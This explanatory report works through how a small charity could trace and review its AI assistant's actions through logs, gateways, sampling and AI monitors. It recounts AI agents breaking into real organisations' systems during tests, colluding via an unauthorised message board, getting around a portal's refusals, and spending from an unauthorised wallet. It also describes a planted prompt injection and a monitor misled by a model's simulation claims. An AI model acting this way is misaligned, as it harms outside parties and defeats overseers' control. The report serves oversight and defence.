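Joined records also create a privacy risk. An identifier that lets the charity follow a task across services could also let those services track the office manager. If a request to an outside company includes the chain of names, that company learns who took part earlier and roughly how large the job was. The draft suggests replacing the chain, before the request leaves the organisation, with a code that only that organisation can look up.

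### Whose name is on the entry?

Tracing activity across connected tools depends on the logs having the right names, and borrowed credentials often make those names wrong. Afi, a backup service, says it must act as a Google Workspace user whenever it needs access, so it backs up a shared drive under the name of one of the drive's managers. Someone who read only the actor column could conclude that the manager had downloaded the entire drive.

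An assistant could appear in the charity's drive log in several ways:

| Credential the assistant uses | Name in the drive's log | What a trustee still couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The office manager's own account | The office manager, perhaps with the app's name | Whether she asked for the action |
| A shared "office" account | The office | Which person or agent acted |
| A connection set up by whoever built the agent | The builder | Who made the request |
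| The assistant's own account | The assistant | Who made the request |
| Its own account, plus a record of delegation | The assistant, acting for a named person | Whether the request justified the action |

Some services already support the better options. Notion, which stores shared documents, lets administrators filter its log by the user, integration or agent that acted. Google's *OAuth log events* page, which describes the log of third-party apps, lists one field for whether an agent performed an action and another for whether a user approved it. The agent details currently cover only Workspace Studio, but Google says it will support other agents later.

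Chat makes the problem harder because many people can give instructions to the same agent. When someone runs one of OpenAI's workspace agents in ChatGPT, the agent can use that person's connection to an app, if the app supports it. In Slack, the agent generally uses a shared connection or one its builder configured, because Slack can't pause the run for each person to sign in.

Suppose the office manager builds such an agent with her own drive connection and adds it to the volunteers' channel. Sam asks why the parcel for flat 4 is going to the neighbour, and the agent opens the case notes. The drive's log would show the office manager's account reading the file, perhaps while she was at lunch. More seriously, Sam could get an answer from a file he has no permission to open.

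OpenAI gives Enterprise and Education customers traces of every run and logs of each connector call, so an administrator at one of these organizations could probably use these records to find Sam's question. Administrators can also control who may publish agents with shared connections. For a channel that includes volunteers, the charity should connect only files that every volunteer may read.

That restriction is blunt, but nobody seems to have a complete alternative. In *The Agent Access Model*, a paper from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, Silverlock considers an agent that serves two colleagues, only one of whom may see revenue figures. The agent leaks the figures if it uses them to answer the other colleague, but it becomes less useful to the team if it uses only what both may see. Existing standards can record who is acting for whom, but Silverlock knows of no widely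 deployed system that tracks who may see each piece of information as the agent retrieves it, summarises it and reuses it in a later answer.

### When agents instruct other agents

An agent can also gain access by asking another agent for help. According to Help Net Security, some of the agents that Arrakis examined could pass a task to a second agent, which ran under its own credentials and returned the output. The first agent's permissions don't change, so a review of them would find nothing wrong. If the charity's assistant can't open the accounts but can message a bookkeeping agent that can, it may be able to get a list of everyone who gave more than $1,000. In the path count, the bookkeeping agent is therefore a source of everything it can read.

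The incident-response agent and the second agent it asked for a fix worked inside one company, whose security team could see both. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a harder case. A user asks for a cheap flight, and her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. She ends up with a business-class ticket she can't cancel. Each company may have a good log, but without linked records she can't tell whose agent made the mistake or who owes her a refund.

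A security incident in July 2026 had the same split on a much larger scale. OpenAI was testing agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Infosecurity Magazine reports that about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Arora comments that none of the agents looked suspicious individually. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July. Neither company could have assembled the full account alone, because Hugging Face had evidence of the break-in and OpenAI had the agents.

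These were tests of hacking ability, and a food bank's assistant is unlikely to do anything similar. But the investigators needed the messages between agents as well as each agent's tool calls, and a charity with two agents that can message each other would need both.

### How many organisations can trace an agent?

Few organisations believe they can reliably trace what their agents do across connected tools. In October 2026 Salt Labs, the research arm of the security company Salt Security, published a survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports that 77% said their agents chained actions across other agents, tools and programming interfaces in sequences that no single team had designed. Only 12.5% said they could consistently trace every agent's full path from instruction to outcome.

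In Salt Security's *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026), 15.7% of respondents said it would take minutes to determine everything that one particular agent had done the day before, while 64.5% said it would take hours or days of manual work. Half of the respondents had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an agent in the past year.

Salt Security sells software for monitoring agents, so it benefits if these numbers look alarming. The respondents also gave estimates, not measured times. The 12.5% figure depends on a strict standard, because an organisation that could trace nine of its ten agents would not meet it. The question about yesterday is more useful because it is concrete and its answers matter for the detection delay. If reconstructing one day's actions takes more than a day, a reviewer who tries to check everything will fall further behind each week.

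The charity can get a better answer in an afternoon by checking its own records. Infosecurity Magazine suggests picking one consequential action an agent took last week and explaining it using only existing records, including which agent acted, why it had permission and what it had read beforehand. The treasurer could try this with the email to Sam and time how long it takes.

### One gateway for every call

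Some organisations may prefer to send every tool call through a single gateway, which checks it against a policy and records it in one format. The trustee would then have one log for the drive, the chat and the email, and would not have to match times across three separate logs.

Silverlock describes a demanding version of this, in which each task gets its own short-lived credential that names the agent, the person it acts for and the job. The gateway allows only the actions listed for that job, and a second control limits which outside network addresses the agent can reach. When the agent requests protected data, the gateway removes some of the agent's remaining abilities before handing the data over and doesn't restore them for the rest of the task.

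In Silverlock's example, a finance agent compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers and posts a summary to colleagues. It can also contact the processor's support desk until it collects the report. One ledger contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do this, and the gateway blocks it. Each action would have been acceptable by itself, so a policy that judged calls one at a time would have allowed the attachment.

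The same policy would have protected the family in flat 4, because the gateway would have blocked any email to people outside the staff once the assistant had opened the case notes. But it would also have blocked the delivery list and the instruction about the neighbour, both of which Sam needed. Silverlock accepts that broad restrictions will stop some harmless work and treats each refusal as evidence for adjusting the policy. Someone has to write a list of permitted actions for every kind of task and then make those adjustments.

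A gateway is also a single point of failure. Silverlock recommends blocking everything if the gateway's controls break down. That is the safe choice, but the charity's assistant would then stop working until somebody repaired the gateway. The gateway's log would also bring together details that used to sit in separate services, so an intruder would need to steal only one file.

The gateway can record only what passes through it. Silverlock lists encrypted traffic, recording failures and activity outside the gateway as gaps. A remote connector may contact further services that the gateway never sees, and a personal AI account that a staff member has linked to her mailbox would bypass it. A record of calls also doesn't prove that what the assistant read influenced what it wrote. It would show that the assistant read the case notes and then emailed Sam, but the trustee would have to compare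 the two texts to learn that a sentence in the email came from the notes.

For a staff of five, a full gateway probably isn't worth the effort. Some products offer a simpler version of the same control. OpenAI, for instance, lets administrators restrict what an agent can put in an app request, which might be enough to limit email to approved addresses.

The charity could also extend the idea of a separate assistant for web searches by splitting its own services between two assistants. One would read the drive and the donor database and answer only the office manager, with no way to send anything out. The other would have the remaining six sources and four of the five channels, because it could no longer share drive links. That leaves 24 paths instead of 40, and none of them starts in the drive or the donor database. The split works only if the two assistants can't message each other and staff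 keep family details out of the chat. The office manager would have to pass the instruction about the neighbour from one assistant to the other, and would presumably leave out the kidney treatment.

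## Do people notice unexpected actions in the records?

A charity with good logs could still miss most of its assistant's mistakes if nobody reads the logs. Several cases from 2026 show how often logs go unread. Anthropic and OpenAI record their agents' test runs in more detail than most offices will, and both employ people to look for misbehaviour. Their agents still got into other organisations' systems without permission, and in most of the known cases the companies took weeks or months to find out.

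### Anthropic's four incidents

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began checking whether anything similar had happened in its own cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model tries to break into a fictional target and is supposed to have no way of reaching a real one.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Staff found worrying transcripts on the first day and had identified three incidents by the end of the second, the earliest from April. Claude had got into the systems of three real organisations while looking for fictional ones. Everyone thought the test machines were sealed off, but they were online because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests,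 had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

The signs were plain once someone opened the transcripts. The most serious incident spanned four runs, in which Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In all four, Claude eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued. Anthropic concedes that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly, and that monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped expose the problem sooner.

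Anthropic wrote to all three affected organisations on 27 July. It could reach only two at first, and they hadn't detected anything either. The only quick response came from a public registry of Python packages, which automatically removed a harmful package about an hour after Claude uploaded it. By then, 15 systems had run the package. Anthropic learned of the upload only from its own search in July.

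That search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic later explained that it had used an AI agent to look for the relevant transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Staff came across the missed runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models independently. In them they found a fourth incident, from January, which was the oldest of the four.

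Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which narrowed the set to 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but nothing else as severe. A person spending two minutes on each transcript would have needed about 150 years of full-time work, so people could hardly have done this stage. The result is reassuring about this type of incident, but a scan for signs of internet access would miss a harmful action that stayed inside Anthropic's own systems.

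Anthropic found the right transcripts but later changed its mind about what they showed. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the model, largely because Claude had written that it believed the real systems were part of a simulation. After a longer study, Anthropic now thinks that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

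### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

In the break-in that prompted Anthropic's search, by contrast, the victim, Hugging Face, noticed first. Fortune (2026) reports that the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July and that the agents took 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Hugging Face commented that such agents increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". One person spending two minutes on each of the 17,600 actions would need nearly 590 hours to read them all. According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face's security team, working with AI agents, had detected and stopped the activity before OpenAI made the connection.

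In the same statement OpenAI said its own security team had discovered the activity internally. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained. Both accounts fit the timeline in OpenAI's later technical report. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced a break-in, but only to ask, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents misbehaving inside its own systems. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

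By then OpenAI had seen several earlier signs:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, another alert led responders to discover that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut that service down and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

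The agents were on the public internet a day after the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as missing warning signs and failing to act on them. Failing to act seems closer to the truth, since people saw all three of these signs and looked into at least two. The leaders responsible for incident response had the alert but lacked context, and OpenAI says the significance of the message board wasn't apparent to them.

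### Eighty-four days in Australia

An OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending in an internal test when an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics refused some of its requests. The agent found another way in and read files that weren't public. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the access to 18 June and OpenAI's notification to 10 September, 84 days later.

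OpenAI found the incident on 11 August, after about 54 days. It then took another 30 days to tell anyone in Australia, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened it almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Prime Minister Albanese's office heard nine days after the email. The public mailbox added only a day and a half to a delay of nearly three months, though Albanese objected to its use.

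The government didn't notice the access on its own, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that an investigation would examine why. Some of the agent's requests may have looked ordinary. Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that the site's archived code pointed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent may not have needed to break in. OpenAI's email to the agency, which became public later, weakens that theory. OpenAI wrote that the model had made the server carry out instructions and had created a small test file there, which is more than opening a page that requires no login. When Martin wrote in late September, neither side had released the agent's activity logs, so outsiders couldn't check.

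The damage was small. The portal held only aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. Officials also looked at the agent's visits to three other Australian sites. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister said those visits appeared "entirely normal".

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes a model that paid for something on 26 June with cryptocurrency from a wallet it had no permission to use. OpenAI discovered the payment in September, at least 67 days later, which is at least as long as it took to find the Medicare access.

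### What made someone look

The table separates the two sides of a case where each learned of it at a different time.

| Case | Did records exist? | What prompted someone to look? | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Yes, transcripts of every run | OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face | About three months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | Yes, but the first search missed them | Staff were gathering transcripts for METR | About seven months |
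| Hugging Face break-in, as Hugging Face saw it | Yes, enough to count 17,600 actions | Its security team and AI agents detected the activity | Probably four days or less |
| Hugging Face break-in, as OpenAI saw it | Yes, along with several alerts | An alert on 19 July about activity in its own systems | 11 days from the start of the attack |
| Australian portal, as OpenAI saw it | Yes, records of the test run | A review it began after the Hugging Face break-in | 54 days |
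| Australian portal, as the government saw it | Unclear from public accounts | OpenAI's email | 84 days |

Both companies had the records they needed in every case but lacked a reason to open a particular transcript, so better logging alone would probably not have shortened these delays much. The Hugging Face break-in directly or indirectly gave them that reason for Anthropic's incidents and the Australian one. If Hugging Face's security team had been less alert, the evidence of those other incidents might have gone unread for longer.

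Hugging Face could notice the agents more easily than a statistics portal could, because they were running commands on its systems and changing things. Changes also exposed agents on a German wiki. Fortune (2026) reported in September that agents had been leaving messages for one another on the wiki's pages, and that its moderators began deleting those pages in June. The moderators didn't need a log, since strange new pages are hard to miss on a site that people look after.

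These delays probably understate how long unexpected actions stay hidden, because they include only incidents that someone has found. OpenAI is still finding more incidents. It had notified dozens of outside parties by 25 September, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* gives a later count of more than a hundred, and reports that the company expects to spend months reviewing about 50 petabytes of data.

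The same problem makes it hard to tell whether detection is getting faster. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 incidents. Most dated from May or June and took months to find or disclose, but the newest, from 6 October, was published within ten days. OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all its training and evaluation traffic, so it may well be catching problems sooner. But a list published in mid-October can include an October incident only if someone found it quickly, and any that take longer to find will appear later.

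### How many records would someone have to read?

An organisation without alerts or tip-offs could read a random sample of its agent's actions. This works for common mistakes but very badly for rare ones.

Suppose a share *p* of the agent's actions is bad and a reviewer recognises a bad one with probability *s*. If she picks one action at random, the chance that it is bad and that she recognises it is *p* × *s*, so the chance that she finds nothing is 1 − *ps*. The chance that she finds nothing in *n* independent picks is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. Therefore:

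Chance of catching at least one bad action = 1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*

The table shows how many actions she must read for a 95% chance of catching at least one.

| Share of actions that are bad | Share of bad actions she recognises | Actions to read | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | All | 299 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 100 | Half | 598 | 20 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | All | 2,995 | 100 hours |
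| 1 in 1,000 | Half | 5,990 | 200 hours |

If the charity's assistant takes 200 actions a day, it takes 4,000 in a month of 20 working days. At an error rate of one in 1,000, four of those are bad. A treasurer who can read 30 logged actions in an hour has about a 3% chance of catching at least one bad action in that time, assuming she judges everything she reads correctly.

The formula somewhat overstates the work when there are few actions to review, because a reviewer wouldn't read the same action twice. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four bad actions in that month's 4,000, a perfect reviewer would need to read about 2,100. That would still take her 70 hours, and she might find one and miss the other three.

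The problem appears at a larger scale in Anthropic's first search, where the three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs. If a reviewer reads a random share *f* of the runs, her chance of missing all six is roughly (1 − *f*)^6. To reduce that chance to 5%, she would have to read 39% of the runs, or about 55,000. Two minutes per run would also be far too little, because the runs in these incidents lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours.

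### Choosing records by risk

A reviewer is much more likely to find a bad action if she starts with the actions that could do the most harm. Suppose that 100 of the month's 4,000 actions opened case notes, paid someone or sent something outside the charity, and that three of the four bad actions are among them. The treasurer can read all 100 in three hours and 20 minutes. If she recognises every bad action she sees, she will find three. If she has only a 50% chance of recognising each one, she still has about an 88% chance of finding at least one. Reading 100 actions at random would give her less than a 10% chance of finding any, even if she recognised every bad action she saw.

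This method depends on knowing where the risk is, and the fourth bad action is not on her list. Perhaps the assistant put a family's address in a calendar invitation, and her list doesn't include calendar changes. She will miss that mistake every month, however carefully she reads. Thresholds have a similar weakness, since an alert set at more than ten families' notes an hour will not trigger at nine.

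Anthropic's first search failed in much this way. Staff looked at the runs in which they believed Claude could have reached the internet, but the January incident was in a set they didn't know about. They were searching because they had been wrong about which machines were online, and they made the same mistake when choosing which runs to search.

The treasurer could guard against this by choosing 80 of her 100 records by risk and the other 20 at random from everything else. Those 20 would have only about a one in 200 chance of including the single bad calendar invitation, but they would be much better at revealing a new habit. If the assistant had started copying addresses into 5% of its other actions, the 20 random records would have about a 64% chance of including an example, and she could then add calendar invitations to her list.

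### People miss rare things in front of them

So far *s* has been fixed, but people tend to get worse at spotting bad cases as those cases become rarer and as they keep working. Psychologists have studied this since the Second World War, when radar operators were missing submarines late in their watches. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in small steps and report each time it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed roughly 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

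People also miss things more often when they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, because they had learned that there was usually no tool to find and stopped looking sooner. If the treasurer behaves the same way, she will miss a larger share of unexpected actions when the assistant is safer and takes fewer of them, and the number of records she must read will grow faster than the table shows.

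People can also look straight at something and miss it because they are searching for something else. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths and added a picture of a gorilla to one of the scans. Twenty didn't report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked right at it. Similarly, a treasurer checking amounts in the records could miss an entry showing that the assistant opened a file it had no reason to open.

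The percentages from these experiments don't carry over directly to logs, because the experiments used pictures, and someone reading a log can sort it, search it and go back. The direction of the results probably does carry over, since Anthropic's testers were reading text on a screen and blocked fewer dangerous commands the longer a session lasted.

Experiments with real agent traces are harder to interpret. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had experts mark the errors in 148 agent traces. The experts marked 841, or nearly six per trace, so skilled people with enough time can find many errors. But the experts' marks became the answer key for testing AI models, so the count can't show how many errors they missed. To measure that, someone would have to plant known errors in the traces first.

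Airports similarly insert images of fictional weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners check, so that screeners see threats more often and managers can measure how many each one catches. The charity's director could add a few invented entries to the treasurer's copy of the log each month, for the same reason that she might mix faulty drafts in with real ones. The treasurer would have to know about this practice, and the director would have to tell her afterwards which entries were false. Otherwise the treasurer might waste a morning investigating a payment that never took place.

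### Would an office do better?

The most dramatic of these cases came from tests in which companies told agents to break into systems, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic thinks the behaviour it found is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That seems right, and it is a good reason to expect fewer bad actions in an office, but it is a weaker guide to whether anyone would notice them. The Medicare case is also closer to office work than the others, since the agent's task was only to look up some figures.

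An office has some advantages over an AI company in noticing unexpected actions. AI companies produce millions of test runs, and usually no one is waiting for the answer. The charity's office manager asked for the meeting to be moved and will probably attend it. She knows the people involved and has 200 actions a day to keep track of, rather than 481 million transcripts. When an unexpected action is visible to other people, she should notice it much sooner than the 54 days an AI company took.

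She is less likely to notice actions that leave no visible change. The charity has no security team, its logs may omit the details that matter, and no other organisation is likely to announce a break-in that prompts the trustees to check. The charity may also have deleted the evidence. Anthropic could still read its January transcripts in August, but a charity that kept its logs for 90 days would have deleted its January logs by then. A short log of which case notes the assistant opened would be cheap to keep for a year.

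The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user hadn't explicitly approved and the assistant couldn't reverse. The user got the classes and so had little reason to look for a problem. The other customer had a reason to complain but might have assumed that the class was full.

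The same could happen with the delivery list that the assistant emailed to Sam. He got the list, as the office manager wanted. Unless a trustee compares the email with the case notes, the first person to notice may be the mother in flat 4, when Sam asks her how the kidney treatment is going. She would need to know whom to tell, and that person would need to check the inbox more than once a month and know how to find the email in the log.

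## Can another AI system do the checking?

A trustee could compare the email to Sam with the case notes in a few minutes, but she would have to do the same for every email the assistant sends. A language model could make these comparisons instead, working as a monitor, which is software that reads an agent's traces or logs and flags some for attention.

An AI monitor can do much of the initial screening, because it reads every record and a person reads only the few it flags. But when bad actions are rare, most of those flags are false alarms. A person still has to judge each one and find out what the monitor misses.

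Companies use monitors because agents produce more records than people can read. Inc. Russia quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who was one of three independent investigators of the July attack on Hugging Face. He said there was so much data that nobody could have worked out what happened without AI.

### A filter, a model and a person

Reading every record with a capable model can be expensive, so some monitors work in stages. A cheap filter discards most of the records, a model reads the rest, and people review the ones it flags as suspicious.

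In Anthropic's wider search for incidents, a filter for signs of internet access passed 9.2 million of about 481 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude. At a hypothetical price of one cent per transcript, reading those would cost $92,000, and reading all 481 million would cost $4.8 million.

Each stage can lose bad records, and the losses compound. If the filter passes on 90% of the bad records, and the model and the person each recognise 90% of those that reach them, the three stages together find only 73%. Neither the model nor the person can recover a record that the filter discarded, so the filter should pass on far more records than seems necessary. Anthropic's filter passed on about 1.3 million transcripts for each of the seven runs in the known incidents.

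Monitors also differ in when they check an agent's work. Watcher, a product from the AI safety company Apollo Research, checks a coding agent's next action before it runs, and can block it or ask a person. OpenAI checks its internal coding agents after they have acted. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, which found that OpenAI's monitor covers about 99.9% of those agents' traffic and delivers its review about 30 minutes later. By then, someone may already have merged the code.

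Catching errors within half an hour would be very fast for the charity, but the errors a monitor misses can matter more than its speed. In the earlier example, the assistant got 1% of delivery addresses wrong, each error cost $200 a day, and a monthly check left an expected loss of $60 per update. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the errors within half an hour and the monthly check finds the rest. The expected loss falls to about $6, with only four cents of it from the errors the monitor caught. A faster monitor would therefore save almost nothing, but raising the catch rate to 95% would halve the loss.

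### About 1,000 false alarms for nine real ones

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions and ten of them are bad. A monitor that catches 90% of bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones would, on average, catch nine of the bad actions and flag about 1,000 good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Good actions | about 1,000 | about 98,990 | 99,990 |

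Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. The monitor correctly classifies 99% of good actions, but there are so many of them that false alarms from the other 1% far outnumber the nine real alarms.

The same calculation works for any monitor. Let *p* be the share of actions that are bad, *s* the share of bad actions that the monitor catches, and *q* the share of good actions that it wrongly flags. Then:

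Share of alarms that are real = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

For half of the alarms to be real in this example, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one good action in 11,000.

This returns much of the work to people. At two minutes each, the 1,009 alarms would take about 34 hours to read. That is far less than the 3,300 hours needed to read everything, but few offices would give anyone 34 hours for it. According to the Oxford and SaferAI analysis, people at Anthropic read about thirty summaries a week from the company's monitoring. At that pace, 1,009 alarms would take almost eight months. The reader would also see more than 100 false alarms for each real one, and people are worse at spotting things when they are rare.

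A second monitor could recheck the alarms. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first monitor's, it would leave about eight real alarms and ten false ones, which a person could read in under 40 minutes. If it made exactly the same mistakes, it would leave all 1,009. The benefit therefore depends on how much the two monitors' mistakes overlap, which is hard to know in advance.

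*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports the same problem in tests of a monitor on agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. The tests looked for silent failures, in which an agent stops before finishing the task but gives a fluent answer and raises no error. With the monitor set to flag 10% of good runs, a quarter of its alarms would be real if 5% of runs failed, but only 6% would be real if 1% failed. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a monitor to rank runs for people to review. The charity's treasurer could then start with the most suspicious run and stop when her hour was up.

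The numbers are more favorable for a small office. In the earlier example, four of the assistant's 4,000 actions in a month were bad, which is ten times the rate in the table above. If the treasurer read the 100 riskiest actions, she would see three of the four bad ones. The next table compares that with two ways of using a monitor that catches 90% of bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, assuming that she correctly judges everything she reads.

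| Method | Actions she reads | Bad actions she finds, on average | Her time |
|---|---|---|---|
| She reads the 100 riskiest herself | 100 | 3 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| The monitor reads all 4,000 | about 44 | 3.6 | about 90 minutes |
| The monitor reads only the 100 riskiest | about 4 | 2.7 | about 7 minutes |

The last method is the quickest, but it would miss the address in the calendar invitation because calendar invitations aren't on the list of risky actions. The charity has few enough records that the monitor could probably read them all at little cost, so it doesn't need a filter.

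### Can a model find the mistake in a trace?

The calculations above assume a 90% catch rate. The closest public evidence comes from benchmarks that measure how well models find errors in agents' traces, and scores on them have risen quickly.

TRAIL tests whether a model can identify the location and type of each error in 148 traces that experts marked by hand. In 2025, Deshpande and colleagues found that the best model scored 11%. Their experts took 30 to 40 minutes per trace.

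Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, raised the score to 62% on research tasks and 64% on software tasks. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judge each step of a trace separately, then ran other checks on the run as a whole. When GPT-5.4 read a whole trace at once, it scored 15% and 1%, and about a quarter of the software traces were too long for it to read.

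Step-by-step checks and whole-run checks are both necessary. In one trace, an agent looked for figures in a video, failed to find them and made some up. The step-by-step checks caught a malformed command but missed the poor search, while the whole-run checks did the reverse. At the charity, a step-by-step check might approve the email to Sam, because opening the notes and emailing a driver are both normal.

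The new scores measure how many of the reported errors matched an expert's mark in both place and type. Nearly four in ten didn't match, and the scores don't count the real errors the system missed. Some mismatches may be the experts' fault, since Madvil and colleagues found that the experts had marked the same malformed command in different places.

Another benchmark, Who&When, tests how well a method can identify the agent and the step that caused the failure in multi-agent runs known to have failed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, and the best method at the time identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time. *DeFA* (2026) describes a method that traces where each step's content came from and what it affected later. That method identifies the right step 52.7% of the time.

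A newer version, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 failed runs. Its creators planted one error in each successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so they know for certain what caused each failure (*ReCast*, 2026). On the text-only runs, even methods simpler than DeFA's find the exact step about 66–72% of the time, perhaps because a single planted error stands out.

A checker could easily get some of these scores without reading the runs. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step was right 67–96% of the time on several sets of customer-service runs, because most of those agents had given up and the labels marked where they stopped. On one part of Who&When, always naming the first step is right about 16% of the time, so the 14.2% from 2025 was slightly below a fixed guess on that part, while 52.7% is far above it.

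The charity's monitor would have a harder job in one respect, because nobody would tell it that a run had failed. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for detecting failed runs, scoring each by how often it ranked a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one. Guessing would score 0.5. The best method scored 0.85 on finished software runs, but the best score on customer-service runs, which are closer to office work, was 0.665.

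Naagarajan and Streif got 0.787 on their own customer-service runs by comparing the agent's internal activity with its activity in successful runs. A charity that rents its assistant from a vendor generally can't see that activity. The charity should therefore measure how well a monitor works on the charity's own records before relying on an assumed 90%.

### Anthropic's monitors and its own incidents

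Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the transcripts of its first three incidents, in which Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its new live monitors, which block an action before it takes effect, caught the behaviour reliably. But Anthropic had built them to stop this kind of escape from a test environment, so the result doesn't show how well they would catch a different kind of failure.

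Anthropic also tested two monitors with broader purposes. One was the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode, which wasn't built to catch this failure. The other was a later check that reads the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. Anthropic designed it mainly to catch sabotage, but also unusually reckless actions like these.

| Model in the incident | Share of actions auto mode would have blocked | Result of the later check |
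|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Would probably have missed the incident; flagged about 1% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Would have caught it; flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| An internal research model | 7% | Would have caught it, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused |

The incident that concerns Anthropic most is one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful software package to a public registry. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the actions as allowed. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and gave the monitor only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

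The later check seems to have needed the reasoning to catch the research model, so removing the reasoning every time would not solve the problem. An organisation could run the check both with and without the reasoning, and raise an alarm if either version finds a problem. That would catch more problems, but could also raise up to twice as many false alarms.

A model's explanations are less likely to affect a simple rule than an AI monitor. Inc. Russia reports that Willison prefers detailed network logs and traditional analysis to AI monitors, and thinks neither OpenAI nor Anthropic watched its network traffic closely enough. An alarm set to go off whenever a test machine contacts an outside address will do so regardless of what the model has written about simulations. The charity could set a similar alarm for when the assistant opens case notes and then emails someone outside the staff. Unlike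 a gateway, the alarm wouldn't block the message. A model or a trustee would have to read each flagged message, because legitimate emails would also set off the alarm.

Monitoring may also become less effective as models change. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

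### Does a check by AI count as a check by a person?

The rule allows only actions that a person could notice and check afterwards. If an AI monitor reads the records and a trustee reads only its three alarms a week, it isn't obvious that the charity is following the rule.

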